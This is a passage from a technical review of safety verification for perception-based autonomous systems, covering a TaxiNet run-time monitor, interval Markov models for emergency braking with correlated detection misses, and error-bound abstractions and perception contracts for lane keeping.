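The requirement tolerates some wrong classes, so the size of an error in metres doesn't determine whether a report is acceptable. If the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right and points 34 degrees to the right, a report of 2.6 metres to the left and 12 degrees to the right is acceptable, although the position is wrong by 10.5 metres. If the aircraft is 2.8 metres to the right and points 12 degrees to the right, a report of 2.6 metres and 11 degrees to the right is unacceptable, because both values fall just inside the middle classes and the controller goes straight. In the coarse model, going straight from there takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The network's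 average errors are much larger than 0.2 metres and 1 degree, so reports like this would be common near the class boundaries.

### Size and computing time

The researchers computed a version of the assumption for use during operation that refers only to the network's reports. With three position classes, this version has 7 states and took 0.08 seconds to compute. With the finest grid, which has 101 position classes and therefore 303 possible reports, it has 301 states and took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

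The computing time grows much faster than the size of the assumption. The computation took 2.9 seconds with 51 position classes, and doubling the number of classes made it 28 times longer. Over the whole range, M₁ grew from 99 states to 92,709. If the computation becomes too slow for larger systems, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping reports that lead to the same decision.

A finer grid also changes the aircraft the model describes. A turn from a straight heading always moves the aircraft sideways by one position class, a distance of more than 5 metres on the coarsest grid and about 16 centimetres on the finest. The results for different grids therefore show how the method scales, but they are not successively better approximations of one aircraft.

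### From a proof to a monitor

Completing the proof would require showing that the real camera and network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible and check the assumption during operation instead. NASA researchers Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh had suggested this long before in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*. They proposed monitoring any assumption that developers cannot prove because the environment is unknown, and starting a recovery action when it fails.

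A run-time monitor for TaxiNet cannot use the aircraft's true state, because the network is used to estimate that state, so the researchers computed the version of the assumption that refers only to the network's reports. Using less information can make an assumption stricter but never looser, and for some systems no sequence of reports satisfies it.

The monitor is a small automaton that changes state with each report. At the start, it accepts every report. After "centre, heading left", which causes a right turn, it accepts only the three reports that cause a left turn. If it receives any other report, the system aborts before the controller acts on it. The researchers used PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft never breaks a requirement with the monitor in place. However, PRISM used the same motion model, so this check does not show that the model is correct for the real aircraft.

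This kind of monitor also needs a network that outputs a simple state estimate, such as position and heading. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that many newer systems pass a learned internal representation directly to the planner. These systems often have no such estimate, and writing formal requirements for them remains an open problem.

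### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

An assumption alone does not quantify risk. Watson and colleagues make this point about contract-based methods in general, which specify what perception must do but cannot quantify the system's safety when perception fails to do it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore brought back the confusion matrices, but only to estimate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. For both versions of the network they compared, the probability of a stop tends to 1 as the horizon grows, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

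With the error rates in the appendix, the monitor on the coarsest grid has a 7.7 per cent probability of stopping the modelled aircraft within two decisions, 49 per cent within ten and 88 per cent within 30. After the first few decisions, it stops about 7 per cent of the remaining runs each time. A better network would lower that rate, but almost every run would still end in a stop eventually, as long as the chance of an unacceptable report does not fall towards zero over time.

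In this model, the monitor rejects a report only if the resulting command would immediately break a requirement. These figures are therefore both the probability that the aircraft stops within a given horizon with the monitor and the probability that it fails within that horizon without the monitor. The monitor turns every modelled failure into a stop and causes no unnecessary stops. It does not make the network's errors rarer, so the aircraft will stop often if those errors would often have caused it to fail.

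In the slides for a 2023 talk, Pasareanu describes the monitor as "safe but prevents the system to operate". Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the monitor stops the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a study of a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft, requires that the safety system activate only when necessary and recommends that designers set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms in advance. The TaxiNet monitor has no missed detections or false alarms in the model, so its usefulness depends entirely on the network's accuracy.

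### The monitor infers the position from past commands

A monitor can guarantee safety even when its only inputs are reports that may all be false, and the sizes of the published assumptions suggest how. With K position classes, each assumption has 3K − 2 states, the same as the number of true states that the modelled aircraft can reach. (There are 3K combinations of position and heading, but the aircraft can never be in the leftmost class heading right or in the rightmost class heading left.) On the coarsest grid, the monitor's seven states correspond one to one with the seven true states in the table.

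This correspondence follows from Păsăreanu and colleagues' deterministic motion model, though they do not discuss it. The aircraft starts in a known state, each report determines a command, and each command determines the next state, so the monitor can compute the modelled aircraft's exact position from the commands so far. It uses each report only to predict what the controller will do next, not as evidence of the aircraft's position. In the model the camera is unnecessary, because a controller with access to the monitor's state could steer perfectly without it.

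A real aircraft needs the camera because wind, a slippery surface or a worn tyre can make its position drift from what its commands imply. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the term "belief support" for the set of states still possible given past actions and observations. In the TaxiNet model this set always contains exactly one state, but even a little uncertainty about the motion makes it grow.

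Suppose an aircraft told to go straight along the centre line sometimes drifts to the right. After one such command, it may be on the line and heading straight, or right of the line and heading right, and the only command that is safe in both states is a left turn. After the left turn, it is either left of the line and heading left, or right of the line and heading straight. The first state requires a right turn, but a right turn from the second takes the aircraft off the taxiway. No command is safe in both, so the monitor has to stop the aircraft whatever the network reports, even if every report has been correct.

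If the engineers leave the drift out of the model, the monitor keeps running but tracks the wrong state. The aircraft may drift to the right of the line while the monitor's state is still "centre, straight". Every command is acceptable in that state, so the aircraft can then turn right. A wrong starting position has the same effect. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible perception error, but only if the motion model is correct.

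It also does not cover faults in the controller. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses the hazards of a similar taxiing system and lists two initiating causes of a runway excursion, obscured centre-line markings that lead to wrong reports and a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line. The monitor predicts each command from the controller's design, so it would not detect such a malfunction.

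### Stopping safely

The guarantee also depends on what happens after the monitor rejects a report. In the model, the run ends and the aircraft stays where it is. A real aircraft keeps moving, and because the assumption is the weakest possible, the monitor intervenes at the last decision before a failure.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* considers taxiing at 25 knots, or about 13 metres per second, on a wet runway. If the aircraft brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure), it needs about 41 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor rejects a report when the aircraft is 2.7 metres right of the line and pointing 11.66 degrees to the right, the mildest case in the last row of the table. Braking in a straight line would carry it another 8.4 metres sideways, to about 11 metres from the line, so it would leave the taxiway even though the monitor had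 worked as designed.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) argue in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that work on run-time monitors often takes a safe fallback for granted. Their counterexample is a delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails, which is dangerous if it is over a road. They define a recovery set as a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the failed perception system. At every step, their controller plans a route into this set alongside its normal route, and takes only actions that keep such a route open. In simulation, their drone slows down before an unsafe strip of ground and crosses only once it has found a way to reach the far side without vision.

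Their motion model includes bounded disturbances, such as wind, which the TaxiNet model lacks, but their guarantee is probabilistic. They calibrate the monitor on recorded runs in which perception failed. If conditions stay the same, the chance that it misses a failure is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is a chosen tolerance and n is the number of recorded failures. The bound weakens when conditions change, whereas the TaxiNet monitor does not depend on the conditions in which images were collected.

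Engineers could build a safe stop into the TaxiNet analysis by also counting as an error every state from which the aircraft cannot brake in time. The same algorithm would then produce an assumption under which the aircraft would stop earlier, but also more often. In the coarse model, the states in the last two rows of the table would probably become errors, and a single wrong report on the centre line would then trigger the monitor.

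## Emergency braking with intervals of probability

A model with intervals of probability is a compromise between the Markov chain for TaxiNet, which needs an exact probability for every error, and the worst-case model, which uses no probabilities. Engineers state a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each error, and the verifier uses the most dangerous values within those limits. Researchers have used such a model to analyse a car that must brake for an obstacle.

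### A worst case taken over probabilities

Suppose a car will stop in time if it detects an obstacle at least once in three frames. If the detector finds the obstacle with probability 0.7, independently in each frame, the car fails to stop in time with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If the engineers know only that the detection probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the failure probability lies between 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.4³ = 0.064. An uncertainty of 0.1 in each direction therefore makes the upper limit eight times the lower one. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) describes this sensitivity and the difficulty of finding exact probabilities as a major problem in modelling probabilistic systems.

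If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the failure probability can also be anything from 0 to 1. The upper limit then means only that three misses in a row are possible, which is the worst-case result. An interval from 0.7 to 0.7 gives the Markov chain again.

The general form of this model is the interval Markov decision process (interval MDP). It has states and actions like an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes it as a set of ordinary MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. For each state and action, an imagined adversary, which *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) also calls "nature", picks probabilities that lie within the limits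 and add up to 1.

A model checker finds the worst choice by working backwards. If no frames are left and the car has not detected the obstacle, the failure probability is 1. With one frame left, the worst detection probability between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.6, so the failure probability is 0.4. With two frames left it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and with three it is 0.064. At each step the failure probability is linear in the detection probability, so the checker only has to compare the two ends of the interval. PRISM supports this procedure, called robust value iteration, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) shows that users only have to write an interval in place of a probability in the model.

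### Earlier models with single estimates

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to turn a confusion matrix for object classes into a Markov chain for a car. The car must stop at a set point if there is a pedestrian on the pavement, and must not stop there otherwise. In their illustrative matrix, the detector classifies a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at top speed has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The detector must therefore report a pedestrian or another object nine times in a row and then a pedestrian, which has probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089. (The paper gives 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

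Detectors usually do better at close range, and a single matrix for all distances cannot show this. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) therefore computed a separate matrix for every 10 metres of distance. They tested YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Using separate matrices roughly doubled the computed probability that a slow car meets its requirements.

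The second version of the matrix also records only whether the detector found any pedestrians in a frame, because a car has to stop whether it sees one or five. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 individual pedestrians (20 per cent), but it found at least one in 22 of the 81 frames where pedestrians were the only objects at that range (27 per cent). The detector had been trained on other data, and even with the better matrices the car met its requirements only about 20 per cent of the time at the lowest speed.

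The braking model that preceded the interval version came from Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*. They ran YOLOv3 in CARLA, a driving simulator, and collected 180,500 pairs of distance and detector output. From these they estimated a detection probability for each 10-metre distance bin and each pattern of the last three outcomes. The car braked only if the detector had found the obstacle in at least two of the last three frames.

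To speed up verification, they assumed that a car is safer when it is slower or further from the obstacle, and removed transitions to safer states from the model whenever a transition to a more dangerous state was also possible. This made model checking about ten times faster. The assumption can fail, for instance when a closer car detects the obstacle more reliably, but the model did not overestimate safety in their tests. In 300 simulated braking runs starting 160 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 20 times.

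All three models treat the estimated detection probabilities as exact. The 31 detections among 152 pedestrians give an estimate of 0.20, but a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.14 to 0.28. Using a single probability for a 10-metre bin also hides any difference between its near and far ends. Păsăreanu and colleagues accounted for sampling error in their TaxiNet study, but not for differences within a position class. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), a later paper from the braking group, proved that its run-time monitors never overstate safety if the underlying model is conservative, but gave only experimental evidence that the model is conservative.

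### How the interval model is built

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, correct for both sampling error and differences within a bin. Their car drives towards a stationary obstacle and must always stay more than 5 metres from it. At each step the controller uses the distance d and the speed v to compute two quantities:

time to collision = d / v,  warning index = (d − v² / 2a) / 2v

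Here a is the car's maximum deceleration, v² / 2a is its stopping distance under full braking, and the 2 in the last denominator is a driver's reaction time in seconds. If both quantities are above their thresholds, the car does not brake. If only one is at or below its threshold, the car brakes lightly, and if both are, it brakes fully. The car does not brake when the detector misses the obstacle, so a miss during braking releases the brakes.

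The model represents the car's motion on a grid of distances and speeds. A car somewhere in one cell may reach any of several cells at the next step, and the model treats the next cell as a non-deterministic choice among them. This technique is standard, but the perception model is new. It is built in three steps.

First, they divide distance into bins, which need not match the cells of the motion model.

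Second, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. If the detector finds the obstacle in k of n frames, the limits p_L and p_U at confidence level 1 − α satisfy

Pr(at least k detections | p_L) = α/2,  Pr(at most k detections | p_U) = α/2.

If the true probability were at the upper limit, for example, a count of k or lower would occur with probability α/2. If the frames are independent, the probability that the interval contains the true value is at least the confidence level, for any n. Scarbro and Mangal chose this interval over the narrower Wilson interval because the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below the confidence level, especially when the true probability is close to 1 or, like a good detector's miss rate, close to 0.

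The researchers use the union bound to divide the permitted chance of error equally among the bins. With 40 bins and 95 per cent overall confidence, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875 per cent.

Third, they widen each interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the average detection probability in the bin, but the car may be at a distance where the detector does worse than average. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to all the data to estimate the detection probability at each distance. They then take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin, and use the interval

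[p_L − δ, p_U + δ].

If the true probability varies by no more than δ within the bin, it stays within δ of its average there. So whenever the original interval contains the average, the widened interval contains the true probability at every distance in the bin.

### Choosing the bin width

A wider bin contains more frames, which narrows the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the detection probability also varies more across the bin. The table illustrates this with a curve from a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues. The detection probability at x metres is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which gives 0.95 at 5 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.18 at 50 metres. The table's figures are for a bin centred on 35 metres, with 900 independent frames for each metre of a 200-metre approach and 95 per cent confidence overall.

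| Bin width | Bins | Frames per bin | Sampling error | Widening | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 800 | 225 | ±0.131 | ±0.006 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 1 m | 200 | 900 | ±0.061 | ±0.025 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 5 m | 40 | 4,500 | ±0.024 | ±0.124 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 20 m | 10 | 18,000 | ±0.010 | ±0.462 | 0.03 to 0.97 |

Of these widths, 1 metre gives the narrowest interval. At 20 metres the interval is so wide that the model is close to a worst-case abstraction. Narrow bins also make the model take longer to check, because they give it more states.

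### The theorem and its unproved premise

Let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe that the model allows, over all choices of transition and all detection probabilities within the intervals. The theorem states that the real system's probability of staying safe lies between P_min and P_max. This holds with probability at least 1 − α_MC over the draw of the data, where α_MC is the total permitted chance of error. (The theorem as printed omits this confidence level, but the derivation supplies it.)

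The proof compares the system and the model one step at a time. If every interval contains the true detection probability for its distance, the adversary can choose the true value at the car's current distance. The motion model also includes the car's true next state after either a detection or a miss. The real system is therefore one of the systems the model allows, so its probability of staying safe lies within the range.

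The theorem requires that the motion model be conservative, which established methods can ensure, and that δ be at least as large as the true variation in detection probability within every bin. Cleaveland and colleagues assume the second condition, report that it "largely" held in their case studies, and leave the theory to future work.

They take the premise to mean that the true detection probabilities follow some logistic curve. Even that would not be quite enough, because the fitted curve is an estimate, and if it is slightly flatter than the true one, δ is too small. The confidence level does not cover this error.

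Fitting a curve of the wrong shape could cause a larger error. A logistic curve in distance can only rise or only fall, so it cannot fit a dip. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle with probability 0.9 across most of a bin but only 0.5 in the middle fifth, where a reflection hides it. The average is 0.82. If the fitted curve changes by 0.05 across the bin and the sampling error is 0.02, the final interval runs from 0.75 to 0.89 and excludes 0.5, the value that matters most for safety. More data would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude 0.5.

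### The tests

In the synthetic test, the researchers replaced the detector with random draws from the logistic curve above, so they knew the true detection probabilities. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. At every bin width, the model's range contained the observed probability of staying safe. Without the widening step, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. Widening by 0.7δ instead of δ was still enough in this test, so the full method is somewhat conservative.

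The second test used YOLO11, a newer version of the detector, in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The car drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. These runs produced 181,000 perception data points, which were used to build the models. The car then drove with the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and hit the Prius 330 times. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a collision.

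The full method's range contained this interval at every bin width. Models built from single estimates, as in the 2023 work by Badithela and colleagues, never contained the true probability. Models with Clopper–Pearson intervals but no widening were right only for small bins.

The researchers also used the logistic curve's own confidence intervals as the detection probabilities. This worked almost perfectly in the synthetic test, because the true curve was logistic. It failed for small bins in CARLA, which they attribute to a mismatch between the logistic curve and the detector's real behaviour. The premise, as they interpreted it, therefore did not hold exactly in CARLA, although the widened intervals were still wide enough.

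A range from 0 to 1 would also have passed this test, so the width of the range matters too. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges as quite conservative for the larger bins in the synthetic test, and leave reducing this conservatism to future work. The CARLA test also checks the collision probability for only one starting distance and speed. The perception data came from a car moving at 6 metres per second, but the braking car started at more than three times that speed, and the model assumes that the detection probability depends only on distance.

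### Misses that come in runs

This assumption also excludes any influence of earlier frames. The 2021 braking model used the last three outcomes because weather and similar car positions can make consecutive detections correlate. In the 2025 model, each detection is a new random draw that depends only on the car's current state.

With a miss rate of 0.3, ten independent misses in a row have probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. If whatever causes a miss lasts for the whole approach, the first miss guarantees the other nine, and the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.3. A test that scores frames one at a time gives the same miss rate in both cases.

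In many designs, accidents come from long runs of missed detections. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program keeps a stopped car ahead in memory through brief gaps in detection. It loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, concludes that engineers need an explicit formula to calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence from single-frame error rates. The formula may have to change with conditions such as rain, which can disturb many frames in succession.

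Several common causes of misses last longer than one frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes most of a detector's chance of success to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In its example from KITTI, another public driving dataset, the detector loses a tracked vehicle for three steps and then finds it again. The study proposes giving each object an unobserved property, "detectable" or not, that changes the probability of detection. Another lasting cause is occlusion, where one object hides another. *PEM* (2023) warns that error rates computed over occluded and visible objects together can be a biased measure of performance.

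Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled such gaps with a two-state Markov chain. One state stands for detection and the other for a miss, and the researchers set the long-run share of each state and the average time spent in it separately. With a miss rate of 0.3, the chance that ten given frames are all misses depends on the average length of a gap as follows:

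| Average gap | Chance of ten straight misses |
|---|---|
| 1.4 frames (independent misses) | 0.000006 |
| 5 frames | 0.040 |
| 20 frames | 0.19 |
| the whole approach | 0.30 |

Piazzoni and colleagues fed errors of this kind into Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulations where the car follows another vehicle to a red light. They argue that in fast-changing traffic, losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error over that period, and that standard accuracy metrics were not designed to measure this.

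### When the intervals still hold

An interval model does not need independent frames, but its intervals must hold given any history. For a bin with limits l and u, the requirement is

l ≤ Pr(detection now | current state and everything that happened before) ≤ u

for every history that can occur. The backward calculation is then still valid, because the adversary may choose a different value at each step, including the true probability given the history so far.

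An interval around the average detection probability usually fails this requirement when misses persist. In the two-state chain with gaps of five frames, the detection probability is 0.7 on average, but 0.2 after a miss and 0.91 after a detection. The interval from 0.6 to 0.8 contains neither value. It bounds the probability of ten straight misses at 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, but the true probability is 0.040. An interval from 0.2 to 0.91 holds given any history and gives a bound of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, which is correct but loose. If the cause of a miss lasts for the whole approach, the detection probability is 0 after a miss and 1 after a detection. Only the interval from 0 to 1 then meets the requirement, which is equivalent to the worst-case statement.

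Adding recent outcomes to the state tightens the limits. In the two-state chain, the last outcome is enough because it determines the probability of the next one. The 2021 model's three outcomes give eight patterns per distance bin, and each needs its own estimate. Some patterns, such as three misses at close range, may be so rare that their intervals are very wide. Three outcomes also cannot fully represent a slowly changing cause, such as fog, if the detector still sometimes finds the obstacle.

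Few studies measure how long a detector's misses last, and Piazzoni and colleagues describe the dependence of errors on time and place as relatively under-explored. Studies that do measure duration must decide what counts as persistent. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which examines how faulty hardware affects object detectors, uses a threshold of 10 frames out of 15. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last half a second, which the study takes as the critical time for reacting to a persistent false target.

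Dependence between frames also makes the intervals less reliable, because the Clopper–Pearson calculation treats every frame as an independent trial. The 181,000 data points in the CARLA study come from 500 approaches, or about 360 frames each. A 5-metre bin contains eight or nine frames from each approach, taken within about a second. If each approach's frames within a bin all agreed, the bin would hold 500 independent observations instead of about 4,500, and the sampling error in the table would rise from ±0.024 to about ±0.07.

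*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes false alerts in surveillance using a common approximation, in which k observations with a correlation time of τ steps are worth about k/(2τ) independent ones. With a correlation time of five frames, 4,500 frames would be worth about 450. Engineers could avoid this correlation by using one randomly chosen frame per approach in each bin, provided the approaches are independent. The resulting intervals would be valid for the average detection probability, but engineers still could not tell from them how long a miss lasts.

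## Lane keeping and landing with a fixed bound on perception error

In the braking models, the detector either finds the obstacle or misses it. A lane-keeping car relies on a numerical estimate, such as its distance from the centre of the lane, and a small error may do no harm. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign looks for a set of estimates around the true value that the controller can use and still keep the car safe. The group gives a worst-case proof that the closed loop is safe if every estimate falls inside the set, then measures statistically how often the real network's estimates do.

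### A wider bound covers more images until the proof fails

Suppose a car 2 metres wide drives in a lane 4 metres wide, so it stays in the lane as long as its offset y from the middle is at most 1 metre. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset ŷ, and wind moves the car by up to 0.1 metres:

y_{t+1} = y_t − 0.5 ŷ_t + w_t,  |w_t| ≤ 0.1

If the estimate is never wrong by more than r, then |y_{t+1}| ≤ 0.5 |y_t| + 0.5 r + 0.1. A car that starts in the lane therefore stays there if 0.5 + 0.5 r + 0.1 ≤ 1, which means r ≤ 0.8. With a larger r, the model contains a run in which the error and the wind always push the same way and the car leaves the lane. The table assumes that the network's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

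| Error bound r | Images within the bound | Largest long-run offset | Safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 68.3% | 0.5 m | succeeds |
| 0.6 m | 95.4% | 0.8 m | succeeds |
| 0.8 m | 99.2% | 1.0 m | succeeds |
| 0.9 m | 99.7% | 1.1 m | fails |
| 1.2 m | 99.99% | 1.4 m | fails |

The perception error exceeds the best provable fixed bound on 0.8 per cent of the images. A bound that varies with the car's position does better, because a car y metres from the middle of the lane can tolerate an error of 1.8 − |y| metres without leaving the lane at the next step. The tolerable error is therefore 1.8 metres in the middle of the lane and 0.8 metres at the edge.

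### Controllers with a margin for sensor error

Control theorists often start from the error bound and design a controller that tolerates it. Dean and colleagues did this in 2020 for a vehicle with a learned camera sensor. Their guarantee is robust, but it relies on a simplified, linear model of the vehicle, as Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) note in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*.

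A later method uses a measurement-robust control barrier function. A barrier function is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller must keep it from falling below zero. The measurement-robust version requires this for every state compatible with the estimate. If the estimated offset is 0.5 metres and the error bound is 0.3 metres, the controller needs a command that is safe at every offset from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Other later methods train the perception network to output a set of possible states, then plan a route that is safe for all of them.

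A single error bound for all states works when the surroundings change little. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) consider it too restrictive when the surroundings vary more, because the bound has to cover the worst error anywhere. The Illinois group keeps the controller as it is and varies the bound from state to state.

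### Choosing the set so that the proof succeeds

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, presents the group's 2022 construction. Its main example is a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle. The LaneNet network finds the lane markings, and further software uses them to estimate the distance d from the lane's centre and the heading error ψ. The Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, uses both estimates to steer. The requirement is that the tracking error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never grows from one step to the next.

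The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the states into parts. The researchers covered positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and headings within 15 degrees of the lane, using grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells.
2. Fit the centre of the set. In each cell i, linear regression on sample images gives a formula A_i z* + b_i for the network's typical estimate when the true value is z* = (d*, ψ*). This captures any bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
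3. Find the radius. An optimisation program searches for the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller violate the requirement from some state in the cell. The radius r_i is slightly less than that distance.

The abstraction is then

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A_i z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i } for every state x in cell i.

Images determine the centre, and the safety requirement determines the radius. In the one-dimensional example, if the network reports offsets 0.3 metres too close to the middle, its typical estimate at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres. The estimate must be at least 0.2 metres for the car to stay in the lane, so the radius shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 metres.

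The researchers also checked the controller's C code with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, using M in place of the camera and network. This catches differences between the controller's formula and its code. Building the abstraction took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending on the grid and the set of roads.

The radius is chosen to make the proof succeed, so the proof by itself is no evidence about the real network. In some cells the typical estimate is already unsafe. M is then empty, so the model has no behaviour there and satisfies the safety requirement trivially. Whether the proof applies to the real car depends on how often the network's estimates fall inside M.

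### Measured precision

Hsieh and colleagues call this rate the precision of the abstraction and measure it separately for each cell. They drew new images uniformly from the cell's states and from the simulated environments, which combined roads with two, four or six lanes and light at day or dawn. If a fraction p̂ of N independent images gives estimates inside the set, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true precision p satisfies

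p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the images. With at least 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, the true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured one. This holds for one cell at a time. For 90 per cent confidence in all 160 cells together, the union bound increases the margin to 0.111.

On the finest grid, the measured precision was above 90 per cent in several cells. It was lowest in the corners of the grid and in the middle of the lane. In the corners, the car is far from the centre and points away from it, so even a modest perception error is dangerous. The car is safest in the middle, but a perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so almost any wrong estimate makes that error grow and violates the requirement. When the researchers required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, precision was no longer low in the middle but remained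 low in the corners.

Precision also rose with smaller cells, because the radius must suit the worst state in each cell. It rose too when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads, but the result then applies only to those roads. A second case study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, showed the same pattern with a different network and controller.

### What the precision does not determine

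Păsăreanu and colleagues object that probabilistic soundness of this kind does not give a probability that the whole system is safe. Hsieh and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures. They sampled states and environments uniformly, but a real car spends most of its time near the middle of the lane, and nobody has established how often it encounters each type of road and lighting.

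Even with the right sampling distribution, the precision does not determine what happens after an estimate falls outside the set. In the one-dimensional example, 0.8 per cent of the estimates fall outside when r = 0.8. They may all be harmless if they occur one at a time while the car is near the middle of the lane, where it can tolerate an error of up to 1.8 metres. But if they all come from one wet road on which the network always reports an offset of zero, the controller never corrects the car's position, and the wind can push it out of the lane. The precision is the same in both cases, so converting it into a probability for a whole run requires a separate argument about when the estimates outside the set occur.

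The objection limits what the method can claim, but the method is still useful. With 40 cells, the lane-keeping abstraction consists of only 280 numbers (four for A_i, two for b_i and one for r_i in each cell), and an engineer can read from them which way the network tends to err and how much error the controller tolerates. In the first version of the work, Hsieh and colleagues argued that a safety case should show that a system is safe and explain why. They acknowledge that only a study with users could establish whether engineers find the abstraction readable. A map of the precision also identifies the states and conditions in which developers should improve the network or restrict the car's use.

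Păsăreanu called the group's method of providing end-to-end guarantees "very important" in Quanta Magazine's January 2024 article *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. The article reported that Boeing planned to test the method on an experimental aircraft that year.

### Perception contracts as test specifications

A ball around the typical estimate excludes many harmless errors. In the one-dimensional example, a car at the edge of the lane has a true offset of 1 metre, and any estimate from 0.2 to 3.8 metres keeps it in the lane at the next step. An estimate that is too high only makes the car steer harder towards the middle. A ball centred on the true value must stop at the nearer limit, so it covers only 0.2 to 1.8 metres.

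*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) allows more flexible shapes. Its perception contract is a logical formula about pairs of true and estimated values. If a pair satisfies the formula, the controller can act on the estimate without breaking the invariant, the condition that keeps the system safe from step to step. If perception satisfies the contract in every reachable state, the whole system is safe.

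A learner and an optimisation solver construct the contract together. The learner fits a decision tree that accepts all the safe pairs in the training data. The solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and fits a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds no counterexample. Rounding errors sometimes make the solver return only false counterexamples. The researchers then accept the contract, although they acknowledge that they have not strictly proved it.

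One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. When the combined error in distance and heading is small, the contract's only further condition is that the heading error must be below 7.6 degrees in the direction that makes the car steer left. It sets no limit on heading errors in the other direction, which make the car steer more sharply towards the centre.

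The researchers tested the method on 24,144 images from the lane-keeping simulator, divided into 40 regions. In 30 of these, which they call safe regions, every training image gave an estimate that preserved the invariant. In the other ten, at least one did not. They allowed the tracking error to grow as long as it stayed below 1, which avoids the problem in the middle of the lane. At constant speed, their contracts compare with the balls of Hsieh and colleagues as follows:

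| | Balls | Perception contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 94 s |
| Safe training pairs included, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Safe training pairs included, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |

On new images from a scenario with three roads that differed in texture and colour, the contracts classified 99.9 per cent of the pairs correctly in safe regions and 96.4 per cent in the other regions. Astorga and colleagues also call this measure precision, but it counts correct rejections of dangerous estimates as successes, so it differs from how often the network stays inside the set. A contract can therefore score highly even if the network often breaks it.

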